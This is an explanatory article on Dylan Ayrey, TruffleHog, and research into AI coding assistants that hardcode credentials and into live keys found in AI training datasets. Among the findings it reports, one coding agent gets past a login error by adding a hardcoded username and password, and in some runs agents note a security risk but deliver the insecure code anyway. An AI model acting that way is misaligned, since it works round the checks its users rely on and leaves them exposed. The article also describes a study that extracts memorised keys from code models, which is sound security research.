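# Dylan Ayrey on AI coding assistants and leaked credentials

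## Who Dylan Ayrey is and what he has said about AI and credentials

Dylan Ayrey is a security researcher and the chief executive of Truffle Security, a San Francisco company that sells software for finding leaked passwords and keys. He wrote TruffleHog, the free program on which the company is built. More recently he has spoken and written about credentials leaking through artificial intelligence, saying that working keys turn up in the data used to train language models, some of them because people had pasted them into chatbots. His company has also published research on AI coding assistants, which are language models that write or edit code. His colleague Joe Leon wrote the best-known of those studies, so not everything Truffle Security has published on AI is Ayrey's own statement.

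### Secrets and how they get into code

Most programs depend on services that other companies run. A shop's website may use one service to take payments and another to send email, and each service requires proof that a request comes from one of its own customers. The proof is often an API key, a long random string that the program sends with each request. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. Anyone who has the key can use the service as the key's owner does. API keys, passwords, access tokens and private keys are all called secrets, or credentials.

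Hardcoding means writing a secret as plain text in the source code. Developers do it because the program then runs right away on any machine that has the file. The usual alternative is an environment variable, a value the program reads from outside the code when it runs. This takes more effort because someone has to set the value on every computer and server, and a new colleague who copies the code gets an error until she sets it too. So developers put a key in the file for a quick test and leave it there.

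A key in a file on a single laptop may do little harm. But developers commonly keep their code in Git, which records every saved change (a commit) so that they can return to an earlier version, and many publish the whole record on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Deleting the key from the file only adds a new commit without that line. The older commit still contains the key, and anyone who copies the repository (the code and its history) normally receives both commits.

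Git lets an owner rewrite the history and overwrite the published copy with a force push, but this does not reliably remove a secret from GitHub. The researcher Sharon Brizinov went through every force push since 2020 in a public log of GitHub activity and examined the commits that developers had tried to remove. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, he found secrets worth $25,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report security flaws. The dependable remedy is to revoke the secret by cancelling it at the service that issued it, so that every copy stops working. An owner who still needs access rotates the secret by creating a new one and revoking the old one.

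### From a side project to a company

Ayrey wrote the first version of TruffleHog to search Git history for keys that he could report for bounties. In *Truffle Security raises $14 million Series A led by a16z*, Ayrey (2021) recalled that he was unemployed at the time and worked from the couch of Dustin Decker, who later became his co-founder. He found and reported one key in a public Netflix repository, and Netflix later hired him to do security work.

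Ayrey's post dates TruffleHog to 2017. Expa's *Founder Spotlight* (2023), a profile by one of his investors, gives 2016. GitHub data reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms show that the TruffleHog repository was created on 31 December 2016, which probably explains both dates.

According to Expa, one researcher used TruffleHog to find keys belonging to the Chinese drone maker DJI in a script on GitHub. He used them to unlock his own drone so that it could fly over restricted areas, then posted a toolkit that let other owners do the same. The Chinese authorities charged the developer who had shared the code, but not the researcher. The developer received a six-month prison sentence and a $29,000 fine. The case made international news and drew attention to TruffleHog, but Ayrey continued to maintain it on nights and weekends.

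He left Netflix in 2021 to start Truffle Security with Decker, a classmate from the Rochester Institute of Technology, and Julian Dunning, with whom he had worked as a security consultant. Some sources, such as the job board Remote First Jobs, give the founding year as 2019, which is very likely an error. A Truffle Security job advert dates the founding to February 2021, and Ayrey wrote in December 2021 that the three had left their full-time jobs at the start of that year.

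### How TruffleHog tests a secret

Code contains many strings that look like working keys but aren't, such as examples copied from a manual or keys revoked years ago. If a scanner reports all of them, people soon stop reading its reports. In *Introducing TruffleHog v3*, Ayrey (2022) called verification the most critical piece of the new version. To verify a candidate key, TruffleHog tries it against the service that would have issued it.

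An invented case shows the steps. Suppose that an email service, Larkpost, issues keys made up of "lark_" and twenty letters and digits. On Monday a developer commits this line:

`MAIL_KEY = "lark_4tR9wQ2mZx7Bv1Kp8sYd"`

On Tuesday she changes her mind, moves the key into an environment variable and commits the corrected file. On Friday somebody scans the repository.

1. TruffleHog goes through the commits, Monday's included, and looks for the fixed text "lark_". This simple comparison is quick, and it spares the program from running the slower next step on everything.
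2. Where the text occurs, a regular expression (a formula that describes the shape of a string) checks whether twenty letters and digits follow. They do, so the string is a candidate.
3. TruffleHog sends Larkpost a harmless request with the candidate as its key, for example a request for the name of the account.
4. If Larkpost accepts the key, TruffleHog reports a verified, or live, secret, and lists the file, the line, the commit and the email address of the person who made it. If Larkpost refuses, the string counts as unverified, and users can choose to leave such results out.

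For keys to Amazon's cloud service, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the third step sends a GetCallerIdentity request, which returns the account and user the key belongs to. In the Larkpost case, the key still works on Friday because Tuesday's edit changed nothing at Larkpost. Once the developer revokes the key, the next scan will still find it in the same commit, but Larkpost will refuse the request.

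The method works only for services whose keys the scanner recognises. TruffleHog covered 639 types in April 2022 and more than 800 by November 2025, according to Intel Capital's press release *Truffle Security Raises $25 Million Series B to Expand NHI Security* (2025). There is no ready-made test for a password to a company's internal system, though users can write their own, so a count of live secrets will tend to miss such secrets.

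A "live" result also means only that the service accepted the key at the moment of the scan, and it doesn't show what the key can do there. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, a 2026 study of public AI datasets, Ayrey counted 3,343 AWS keys that passed the identity check and 907 that could list the owner's storage buckets, where AWS customers keep files. The others may have had different permissions, or hardly any. Truffle Security sells a separate add-on that works out which resources a leaked Google Cloud key can reach.

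TruffleHog's documentation contains an odd example of the same point. The sample key it shows as verified is live, but it belongs to a user at canarytokens.com, a service that hands out decoy keys and warns their owner when somebody tries one.

A successful test also does not show whether anyone has abused a secret. Evidence of abuse would have to come from the service's records of who used the secret and when, which a code scanner does not read.

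### What Ayrey has said about AI

In his December 2021 post, Ayrey warned that secrets were leaking "out more places than ever", but he did not mention AI. His dated remarks on AI seem to begin in November 2025, though some of the remarks published that month were other people's. The 6 November press release on the company's new funding quotes two investors on AI, Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Nick Washburn of Intel Capital. Ayrey's sentence in it is about products for keeping an inventory of secrets. Ayrey also told Axios about the funding, but the outlet itself added that AI agents are making the misuse of credentials worse.

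On 11 November 2025, Ayrey discussed security for AI agents with the a16z partner Joel de la Garza on an a16z podcast episode, *TruffleHog Creator* (2025). AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks and call on other services by themselves. The episode's full title adds "You Can't Have AI Agents Without Secrets", and according to its summary, agents cannot be reliable unless their secrets are safe. The title and summary are the show's wording, so neither is safe to quote as Ayrey's.

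In March 2026 Ayrey spoke at BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco, about secrets in the datasets on Hugging Face, the website where most openly available AI training data is published. Written accounts of the talk, *Follow the data to learn the secret* (2026), give different figures. In *Hugging Face security analysis*, it4sec reports about 70,000 live secrets from a scan of roughly a quarter of the site, while a machine-written summary gives 100,000. The summary also attributes to Ayrey the claim that automatic selection of training code favours code with hardcoded keys. This second-hand claim is the closest thing on record to a statement by Ayrey on why coding assistants might hardcode secrets.

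The Hugging Face study followed later in the year. It is undated, but it refers to a breach that Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made public in July, so it appeared no earlier than that. By then the scan had covered all the public datasets and found 221,303 live secrets. The study is the fullest statement under Ayrey's name, but a closing credit assigns the research and analysis to the Truffle Security research team, so it is fair to treat the argument as his and the measurements as the company's. It covers how keys reach training data and what they give access to, and does not claim that AI assistants write keys into code. Ayrey contrasts a training set, which has no undo, with Git history, where a force push can scrub a secret. Brizinov's results, and the scanner for deleted commits that he released with Truffle Security, suggest that the contrast is weaker than Ayrey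 presents it.

Leon, rather than Ayrey, wrote two research studies for the company that Ayrey runs. The first, from December 2024, was about coding assistants that recommend hardcoding credentials. Vumetric's *12,000+ API Keys and Passwords Found in Public Datasets* (2025) reports that the second, from February 2025, found nearly 12,000 live secrets in a dataset used to train language models. Leon also wrote a later study of Google API keys, which Google had long told developers were not secret. According to tl;dr sec, he found nearly 3,000 of these keys on public websites, and they now also gave access to Gemini, Google's AI model.

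Ayrey is not known to have commented directly on "vibe coding", the practice of building software by describing it to an AI and accepting the code with little or no reading. He posts on X as InsecureNature. He has also appeared on the Risky Business podcast. In *Snake Oilers*, the host, Gray, says Ayrey's part will cover TruffleHog's latest features and the company's work on remediation. His description of that part does not mention AI.

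### His commercial interest

Truffle Security makes its money from organisations that worry about leaked secrets. Ayrey told Expa that the free and paid versions of TruffleHog share a detection engine, and that larger customers fund the free version by paying for extra features. Outsiders can therefore check the company's reports by running the same detectors on the same public data, although few could afford to repeat a scan of 7.6 petabytes. In a November 2025 press release, the company said it had more than doubled its revenue within a year.

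Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the podcast's host, led a $14 million funding round for Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, in 2021. Casado (2021), in *Investing in Truffle Security*, wrote that the firm invested because a disclosed secret was central to almost every large breach it had looked into, though he published no figures. In November 2025 the firm and Intel Capital led a further round of $25 million, which brought the total raised to over $40 million, according to Arghire in *Truffle Security Raises $25 Million for Secret Scanning Engine*. The episode with Ayrey came out five days after the round was announced. The episode's web page carries a general notice that a16z may hold investments in companies it discusses.

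Hugging Face also has ties to Truffle Security. It runs TruffleHog on uploads to its public repositories, and its chief technology officer, Julien Chaumond, contributed code to the scanner during the 2026 study. Ayrey discloses both facts in the study, where he also writes that Hugging Face did not cause the leaks. He may well be right, since most of the keys had leaked elsewhere first, but he is judging a partner. In the same study, he advises AI companies to scan datasets before publishing them or training on them, a job Truffle Security's software does. His main advice to owners of exposed keys is to rotate them, which doesn't require buying a scanner.

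## Why coding assistants write passwords and keys into code

The best-known test of whether AI coding assistants recommend hardcoding is small and, for this field, old. In *LLMs are Teaching Developers to Hardcode API Keys*, Leon (2024) gave popular language models two short Python tasks. One was to send a message to a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the other was to make a one-dollar charge through Stripe, a card payment processor. Slack's documentation recommended an environment variable for the key, whereas Stripe's recommended writing the key into the code. Leon gives the number of models as ten in his opening summary and nine further down.

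Most of the answers hardcoded the key. Most of the Slack answers were unsafe, even though following Slack's advice would have made them safe, so the models weren't simply following each company's advice. The newest and most capable models did best.

The safe and unsafe answers differ in a single line. For the Slack job they look roughly like this:

```python
# unsafe: the key is part of the code
client = WebClient(token="xoxb-your-token-here")

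# safe: the program reads the key when it runs
client = WebClient(token=os.environ["SLACK_BOT_TOKEN"])
```

The unsafe line contains only a placeholder, so nothing leaks until the user replaces it with her real token and commits the file. Leon worried most about people with little or no coding experience, who have no reason to suspect that the suggested line is bad.

Leon then gave GPT-4o the same two prompts in Microsoft's code editor, VS Code. The model used environment variables in the file-editing view but hardcoded the keys in the chat window. Leon intercepted the traffic to find out why, but neither view had sent the model any instructions about security. He did find that a server-side filter had labelled the chat answer "Hardcoded Credentials". VS Code still showed the code, with a small line below it reading "1 vulnerability", which Leon overlooked about ten times.

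Leon doesn't mention repeating his prompts, and the same model can answer the same request differently. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) ran 560 combinations of task and settings three times each with coding agents. In 22% of the combinations, some runs produced the security flaw under study and others didn't. Leon's results are therefore weak evidence about any single model, though the pattern across nine or ten of them is harder to attribute to chance. Others had also seen the problem before Leon. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) describes an earlier study in which Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, wrote flawed code in all three scenarios about hardcoded credentials, roughly half the time.

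### What the models learned from

Leon suspected that the models had learned the habit from code written by people. To find out how much such code they might have seen, he scanned part of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many AI developers use for training. The results are in Leon (2025), *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*.

The archive for December 2024 holds 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion pages. A TruffleHog scan of its 90,000 files, run on twenty servers, found 11,908 live secrets of 219 types. These appeared on 2.76 million pages, about 0.1% of the total. Some press reports wrote 2.76 billion, which is more pages than the archive contains. The pages far outnumber the secrets because people reuse keys. 63% of the secrets appeared on more than one page, and one WalkScore key appeared 57,029 times.

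Live keys, though, are only a small part of the material from which a model could learn to hardcode credentials. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, without testing whether the keys in it work. If `api_key =` is usually followed by a string in quotation marks, the model learns to put one there, whether the strings it was trained on were working keys, revoked keys or the words "YOUR_KEY_HERE". Leon's count of 11,908 includes only live secrets, the ones a stranger could use. He writes that the archive holds far more strings that merely look like secrets, but he gives no figure for them.

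The scan is also fairly indirect evidence about the models in the first test. Leon published that test on 12 December 2024, so those models cannot have learned from the archive he scanned, which dates from the same month and can only stand in for earlier ones. AI developers usually filter such archives before training, but Leon scanned this one unfiltered. Many of the keys, including nearly 1,500 for the email service Mailchimp, were in the code of web pages, not in Python scripts like the ones he had asked the models for.

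Collections of source code are more relevant. In his later Hugging Face study, Ayrey counted 51,571 live keys in The Stack, a public collection of code for training models, and in its copies. He says he cannot tell what is in the training data of ChatGPT or Claude because the companies keep it private. Leon calls training data "just one" influence, along with fine-tuning, alignment methods and the wording of the prompt.

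### Whether a quality filter makes it worse

A more specific explanation is that automatic selection favors code with hardcoded keys. According to one sentence in the machine-written summary of Ayrey's BSidesSF talk, sandboxes (closed-off environments where programs can run without doing damage) tend to keep those samples because they "execute cleanly". The shorter account by it4sec doesn't mention this claim. Anyone quoting Ayrey on it would need to check the recording of the talk on YouTube.

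People who assemble code for training presumably want samples that work, and one easy way to get them is to run every sample in a sandbox and discard those that crash. A sample with a hardcoded key has everything it needs to run, but one that reads `os.environ["SLACK_BOT_TOKEN"]` crashes because nobody has set that variable in the sandbox.

In a hypothetical collection of 100 hardcoded samples and 100 others, 90 of the hardcoded samples might run but only 20 of the others. The filter would keep those 110 samples, raising the hardcoded share from 50% to 82% without anyone choosing insecure code.

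The size of the effect depends on what the filter accepts as a successful run. If the program has to get a proper reply from Slack, a dead key fails too, and without an internet connection both kinds of sample fail. The hardcoded samples have an advantage if the check ends before the program contacts Slack, if a dummy service answers in Slack's place, or if the key happens to be live. Sandbox operators could also remove much of the difference by setting dummy values for common variables. The claim is plausible, but the summary of the talk contains no survival rates, and the written record includes no measurement of the effect.

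Leon worried in 2024 that the output of today's models may become training material for tomorrow's, and such a filter would strengthen that effect. Suppose a model trained on the invented collection hardcodes credentials 82% of the time, and the next collection consists only of its output. Each pass through the filter multiplies the ratio of hardcoded to safe samples by 4.5 (90 divided by 20), so after the second pass the ratio is about 20 to 1, and 95% of the samples contain hardcoded credentials.

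Real training data also includes human code, and developers train their models further afterwards, so a change this steep is unlikely. Leon raised the loop as a worry about the future and didn't measure it. He found that the newest models did best, which, if anything, suggests the opposite.

### How well training data explains the habit

A direct test would train two models on the same code, but with the hardcoded keys in one copy replaced by environment variables. If the model trained on the edited copy hardcoded fewer keys, that would show that the training data causes the behavior. Neither of Leon's studies included this test.

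Deleting real keys from the data would not be enough for such a test. *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (2024) recommends cleaning training data with scanners such as TruffleHog. That should make it harder for a model to repeat somebody's key, but the many samples with "YOUR_KEY_HERE" would remain, and by Leon's argument a model learns the same habit from them.

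Some evidence suggests that the setting in which a model writes code matters a good deal. In VS Code, GPT-4o gave both the safe and the unsafe answer, depending on the view. Deng and colleagues had coding agents redo tasks in which an earlier agent had introduced a security flaw. With a plain request, the flaw came back in 25.7% of runs. When the request added that the code should be ready for production, the rate fell to 11.0% with the same model. These figures cover many kinds of flaw, not only exposed secrets, but they fit the idea that a model has learned both the safe and the unsafe way and that the request influences which one it uses. A question in a chat window perhaps resembles a tutorial, where hardcoded keys are normal, more than a real project.

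### Whether models repeat real keys

Leon did not show any model giving a user somebody else's key, which is a different problem from suggesting that she hardcode her own. *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023) tested six code completion tools for this by removing keys from files and having the tools fill the gaps.

Copilot made 8,127 suggestions, of which 2,702 counted as "valid", according to an explanation of the study by GitGuardian, which sells its own secret scanner. A copy of the explanation on DZone adds that Amazon's CodeWhisperer produced 129 valid secrets in 736 suggestions. "Valid" here means that the string had the right format, looked random enough, and contained no repeating pattern or common word such as "EXAMPLE". A model trained on thousands of Amazon keys can generate a new string that passes these checks.

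Two of the keys are known to have still worked. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of the research, cites the result as thousands of credentials exposed from training code, which is more than the count of valid strings can support. In the original study, the researchers were trying to extract keys, and they gave each tool the text surrounding a key it might have seen. The study proves that a code model can reproduce a working secret, but it doesn't measure how often that happens to a developer who isn't trying to extract one. The tools it tested are also several generations old.

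### Secrets that the assistant makes up

An assistant can also put a secret into code when the user hasn't pasted one. Many web applications need a secret string to sign login tokens. When a visitor logs in, the site gives her browser a signed token, often in a format called JWT, that records who she is and what she may do. Anyone who knows the string can sign a token that makes him an administrator, so the string has to be random.

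Bogdan Calin, a researcher at the security company Invicti, had various models generate more than 20,000 web applications and examined the strings they used. He explained in *20,000 Apps Under the Sea*, a podcast interview with Murphy and Bergquist (2025), that each model tended to reuse particular strings. GPT-5 often wrote "supersecretjwt", and Claude Sonnet often wrote "your-secret-key-change-it-in-production". The string "supersecretkey" appeared in about 1,100 of the applications, roughly one in twenty. An attacker who suspects that an AI wrote a site can try a short list of such strings on it.

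Leaving "supersecretkey" as the signing key is in one respect worse than leaving the Slack placeholder, because the application still works. A user who forgets to replace "xoxb-your-token-here" finds out at once, when Slack rejects the request. A count of live secrets will also miss "supersecretkey", because there is no outside service to test it against.

Calin, like Leon, blames the training data, and thinks different models repeat different examples because their makers trained them on different code. He adds that language models are bad at producing random strings, which cleaner data would not fix. An assistant can avoid this problem by writing code that calls a random number generator, but it has to identify when one is needed.

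### Whether newer models still do it

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Leon's two prompts with current models, but tests from 2026 show that models still hardcode credentials. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) lists hardcoded credentials among the weaknesses that the tested models, including GPT-5, largely shared.

Vaughan (2026), in *The Security Decisions AI Agents Make*, summarises a test in which Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini each built an allergy tracker and a multiplayer game, without any guidance on security. One of the ten recurring problems was a hardcoded fallback secret for signing tokens. In Python it would look like this:

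```python
secret = os.environ.get("JWT_SECRET", "supersecretkey")
```

The line reads an environment variable, as it should, but if the variable is missing, the program uses the fixed string instead of stopping. The code looks like the safe version and runs on any machine. If the owner forgets to set the variable on the public server, the site uses one of Calin's guessable secrets.

In the most detailed study of finished applications, Deng and colleagues collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI agents had written at least 90% of the code, and examined 200 that were running on the public internet. These 200 had 1,186 security flaws in total, and 91% had at least one. The researchers didn't count hardcoded secrets separately, but they attributed 72 of the flaws to security steps that the agent had left to the user. The most common results were exposed secrets, published environment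 files and unchanged default passwords.

A key can leak even when the assistant writes code that reads it from an environment variable. Developers often keep the values of these variables in a file next to the code. Experienced developers tell Git to ignore that file, but someone who doesn't know to do this may publish it with everything else, making the key as public as if the assistant had hardcoded it.

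In other cases, agents hardcoded credentials because of their instructions or the pressure to get something working. In one project, the agent followed directions in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code, to put an OpenAI key into the code and protect it by shifting its letters along the alphabet, which anyone can undo. In another, an agent got around a login error by adding a second way to log in, with a hardcoded username and password.

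The repeat runs mentioned above used three GPT-5.6 models and 70 of the flaws. Across all settings, the flaw came back in 434 of 1,680 runs. In 90 of those, the agent noted the risk while it worked but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or comment attached. VS Code did much the same in Leon's test. The strongest model was no better overall than the middle one (26.2% against 25.7%), while the weakest was clearly worse, at 39.5%.

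### How often AI-assisted code leaks a secret

All of this concerns what assistants write, not how many real secrets people publish. The largest count of published secrets is GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). In 2025 the company scanned 1.94 billion public commits on GitHub. It found a secret in 1.5% of them, and in 3.2% of the commits made with Claude Code.

The comparison doesn't show that Claude Code caused the difference. People who use it may be less experienced than other developers, or may build more things that need keys, such as applications that call AI services. GitGuardian recognises Claude Code's commits by a line that names the tool as co-author. Code that a developer copies from a chat window doesn't add that line, so the commits counted as human probably include a good deal of AI-written code. GitGuardian stresses that the developer controls the commit,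 and may have ignored a warning or told the assistant to include the key.

From April 2025, Claude Code commits also had on average about twice as many lines as the others, and so about twice as many chances to include a key. The rate of leaked keys per line may not have differed much between the two groups.

The gap also closed during the year. Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 by December, level with the human rate. GitGuardian links the fall to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. But it also reports that commit sizes had evened out by the end of the year, which could explain part of the fall, though elsewhere in the same report it describes AI-assisted commits as still consistently larger. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) mentions the convergence, but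 its headline applies a finding about one tool to assistants in general.

The 3.2% also conflicts with GitGuardian's own monthly figures. If 3.2% of the year's Claude Code commits contained a secret, they averaged at least 32 secrets per 1,000 commits, but the worst month had only 31. By December, when Claude Code commits had grown to 2.16 million a month, the rate was less than half of that. GitGuardian doesn't explain the discrepancy, and if its monthly figures are right, the true average for 2025 was well below 3.2%. The company sells the scanner used for the count, and its total includes secrets that it could not test against any service. The December figure is the better one to quote for a claim about AI assistants today, and it shows no difference between Claude Code's commits and everyone else's.

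## How keys given to chatbots and agents spread

A chatbot that only answers questions about code needs no access to other services, but a coding agent that updates a website, looks something up in a database and posts the result to Slack needs a credential for each. The title of Ayrey's a16z podcast episode, "You Can't Have AI Agents Without Secrets", refers to this need. If agents cannot work without secrets, then as people use more agents, they will have more secrets that could leak.

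GitGuardian's chief executive, Eric Fourrier, makes the same argument in *Why AI-Generated Code Is Raising the Stakes for Secrets Management*. He says that agents need access to data and systems to be useful, and that many organisations still provide it by giving them secrets, which then turn up in code and tickets and on laptops.

The extra secrets are more dangerous the longer they remain valid. If a service gives the agent a credential that expires after an hour, a leaked copy is soon useless, but a key that works until somebody revokes it remains a risk in every file and message that contains it.

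The episode's summary also promises an explanation of "why leaks are actually getting worse". Leaks are increasing in absolute numbers. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. But the number of commits grew by 43%, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. Leaked keys to AI services rose faster than commits, by 81% to nearly 1.28 million. They made up only about 4% of the total, and many presumably belonged to ordinary applications that call a language model, not to agents.

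Agents may also make a leaked key easier to exploit. In another a16z episode, Ayrey and Feross Aboukhadijeh, the head of the software security company Socket, discussed AI models that attack systems by themselves. The episode's description lists leaked credentials as a topic but doesn't include what either man said about them.

### Keys in agents' settings files

Claude Code asks the developer before running a command she has not yet permitted. If she chooses "allow always", it saves the exact text of the command in a settings file in the project folder so it doesn't have to ask again. *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys*, by the security company Lakera, explains how a key in such a command can become public.

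Take the invented email service Larkpost again. The developer's program now reads its key from an environment variable, and Claude Code wants to test it. The agent sets the variable at the start of the command, the developer chooses "allow always", and the settings file now looks roughly like this:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm test)",
      "Bash(MAIL_KEY=lark_9cXp4Lw7Tn2Rb6Ys1Gd8 node send.js)"
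    ]
  }
}
```

The settings file contains a key, though the source code doesn't. The developer then publishes her project on npm, the public registry where JavaScript programmers download code packages. The publishing tool includes everything in the project folder except what she has told it to leave out. By default, it includes Claude Code's folder without warning her. That folder is hidden, and most developers never open it.

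Lakera checked about 46,500 new and updated npm packages and found the settings file in 428 of them. Credentials appeared in 33 of those files, or one in 13. The 33 files were in 30 packages, about one in 1,550 of those checked. Some of the credentials were tokens for publishing on npm, which a thief could use to release a doctored version of somebody's package. Others were test passwords for accounts on developers' own machines, which are of little use to a stranger.

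TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* describes all the credentials as live, but Lakera doesn't report testing any of them. TechTalks also points out that Claude Code is working as designed. Typing a key into a terminal used to be fairly safe, because people rarely publish their command history.

Keys also leak from the files that list the tools an agent can use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting language models to outside services such as search engines and databases, many of which require a key. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub. It blames much of this on popular setup guides, which often include instructions to write the key directly into the file. Stripe's documentation had similar instructions for source code in Leon's test.

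Only 2,117 of these secrets, or 8.8%, were valid. The others probably include revoked keys, placeholders and secrets GitGuardian couldn't test. GitGuardian found that Google API keys were the most common valid secrets, at 19.2%, followed by PostgreSQL database logins at 14%. Keys for Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave Search, which agents use to search and read the web, made up another 34%. A stolen search key mainly costs its owner money, but a stolen database login may expose other people's data.

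MCP files are still a minor source of leaks. The 24,008 secrets equal less than 0.1% of the new secrets that GitGuardian found on GitHub in 2025.

Machines on which agents might run often already hold many other secrets. GitGuardian analysed what the malware Shai-Hulud 2.0 stole from 6,943 machines in late 2025 and found 33,185 different secrets, each appearing about nine times on average. An agent with access to all the files on such a machine could read the same secrets. But 59% of the machines were servers that build and test software, so the figures are a poor guide to what is on a developer's laptop.

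### The scan of Hugging Face

Ayrey's Hugging Face study is about where leaked keys end up, whether or not AI was involved in the leak. Truffle Security copied the site's public datasets, including every branch and large file, converted archives and other formats into plain text, and ran TruffleHog with verification on. It scanned 186.9 million files totaling 7.6 petabytes, about 19 times as much data as Leon's scan of Common Crawl, and found 221,303 different live secrets in 6,003 datasets.

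The scan covered about 815,000 dataset repositories, so fewer than 1% held a live secret. The share is 0.9% counting only the roughly 670,000 that TruffleHog scanned cleanly. TruffleHog may have missed keys in the other 145,000. Hugging Face lists 1,130,423 datasets, presumably because the site has grown since the scan.

The small share is only partly reassuring, because AI developers rely heavily on some of the affected datasets. Besides the live keys in The Stack, Ayrey counted 28,110 in the Allen Institute for AI's Dolma family of training corpora.

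The study's final total, which is the figure to cite, is lower than the interim figures from Ayrey's BSidesSF talk might suggest. Scaling up it4sec's figure of 70,000 for a quarter of the site would give 280,000 for the whole site. But the study counts each secret only once, and the later parts of the scan would have found many keys that were already counted. Owners may also have revoked some keys in the meantime.

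The study must be later than 1 June 2026, the date one aggregator gives, because Ayrey cites the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which involved stolen keys.

### From one chat to 1,131 datasets

The most widely copied key Ayrey describes started in a conversation with ChatGPT. It is a key to Infura, a service that connects programs to the Ethereum blockchain.

1. Somebody pasted the key into the conversation.
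2. The conversation became part of WildChat, a public collection of chats for research. WildChat's creators had offered people free use of ChatGPT through a page of their own, in return for permission to collect and publish what they typed.
3. Other people made new datasets out of WildChat by selecting, filtering or mixing its conversations. They published these on Hugging Face too, with the key still in the text.
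4. By the time of the scan, the key was in 1,131 public datasets and at 10,162 places in their files. TruffleHog tried it, and Infura still accepted it.

The key counts only once towards the 221,303 secrets, but it appears in almost a fifth of the 6,003 datasets in which Ayrey found any live secret, so one person's mistake substantially increased the number of affected datasets.

OpenAI did not publish this conversation. Pasting a key into the ordinary ChatGPT website does not add it to WildChat, though it does give the key to another company. The case shows how far a key can spread once a chat is public, but not how often private chats become public.

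Ayrey writes that revoking the key at the source "does nothing about the other 1,130 copies". That would be true of deleting the key from WildChat, but not of revoking it at Infura, as Ayrey makes clear later in the study.

Another key from a chat, an AWS key tied to a Brazilian lending company, could have done more damage. Somebody had pasted it into a chatbot along with code that used boto3, the standard Python library for AWS. The conversation ended up in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chats from a website where visitors could try out different language models. From there it spread to about 18 copies. If the code had read the key from an environment variable instead of hardcoding it, pasting the code would have revealed only the variable's name.

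People can also leak a key through an AI tool without typing it into a chat. According to it4sec, Ayrey's talk covered ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program that could store a user's whole workflow inside the picture file. The workflow included prompts and sometimes API keys, which anyone who received the picture could extract.

### How many of the keys leaked through AI

Ayrey calls chatbots "a new leak path", but he gives no total for the keys that came from chats. Most of the 221,303 keys leaked because people left them in code on GitHub or on web pages, which The Stack and Common Crawl then collected. A developer's key can therefore end up in AI training data even if she has never used AI.

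About 97,000 of the secrets (44%) were in more than one dataset, and 19,380 were in ten or more. Ayrey traced 99.3% of those 19,380 through the big collections of scraped code and web pages. If he doesn't count chat logs among these collections, at most about 136 keys reached ten or more datasets from chats or any other source.

People who make a new dataset usually start from an existing one and copy any keys it contains along with the rest of the data. Two nearly identical uploads of stack-edu, a selection of code from The Stack, share all 19,977 of their live keys. That pair accounts for about a fifth of the secrets found in more than one dataset, so the 44% partly reflects duplicate uploads.

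A few keys leaked because people who built datasets included their own by mistake. The scan found 787 live tokens for Hugging Face itself. Of those that Truffle Security could trace, about 700 had come from somebody else's data, but in 63 cases the owner had put the token into their own dataset, often in a notebook, cache file or backup. One of these tokens belonged to the head of product at an AI infrastructure company and had write access to the account. But every cloud and database key that the team could trace belonged to someone other than the dataset's publisher.

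### What the keys could do

Ayrey says people sometimes ask how many of the keys in such counts really matter. He answers with a breakdown by service:

| Kind of secret | Live secrets | Access |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub tokens | 349 | 223 had full write access to code repositories, and 110 could publish packages |
| Docker Hub tokens | 318 | Could upload images, which are ready-to-run copies of software |
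| Google Cloud service-account keys | 8,557 | Covered 3,811 projects, and 1,926 keys had access to databases |
| AWS keys | 3,343 | 907 could list storage buckets |
| Database logins | 8,594 | Opened databases with 3.5 terabytes of data in total |
| Slack tokens and Mailgun keys | 5,885 | Could allow a thief to pose as a company in messages or email |
| Hugging Face tokens | 787 | 237 had write access |
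| Keys to AI services | 11,496 | Could run language models at the owner's expense |

These add up to about 39,300, or 18% of the total. The text of the study covers the rest, which include the Infura key, in much less detail.

The GitHub tokens worry Ayrey most, because a thief could use them to alter software that other people install. One belonged to the founder of a widely used MCP registry (a directory of tools for AI agents), whose account was connected to the official MCP organisation. That organisation's repositories have more than 178,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) in total. Ayrey doesn't say whether the token could change those repositories. He also looked for live tokens for npm and PyPI, the package registries for JavaScript and Python, and found none.

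The number of live secrets is a poor measure of the possible damage, because a few of them account for much of it. Many of the database logins look harmless. The median MongoDB database was 2.8 megabytes, and names such as "test" and "myfirstdatabase" suggest tutorials and hobby projects. But the largest held 617.7 gigabytes, and another login was for a server tied to an American defence contractor.

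Ayrey says one secret gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data about roughly 3.7% of the world's population, which would be around 300 million people. He promises a separate post about it. The study says the team looked only at metadata, such as database size, and read no stored data. It doesn't explain how the team could estimate the number of people from metadata.

### The estimate of $920,000 a year

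Ayrey also puts a dollar value on some of the keys to AI services. The scan found 742 live OpenAI keys and 26 live Anthropic keys. A new paying account with either company can spend $100 a month by default, so he multiplies the 768 keys by $100 and by 12 months. The result is $921,600, which he rounds to $920,000 and calls "the floor".

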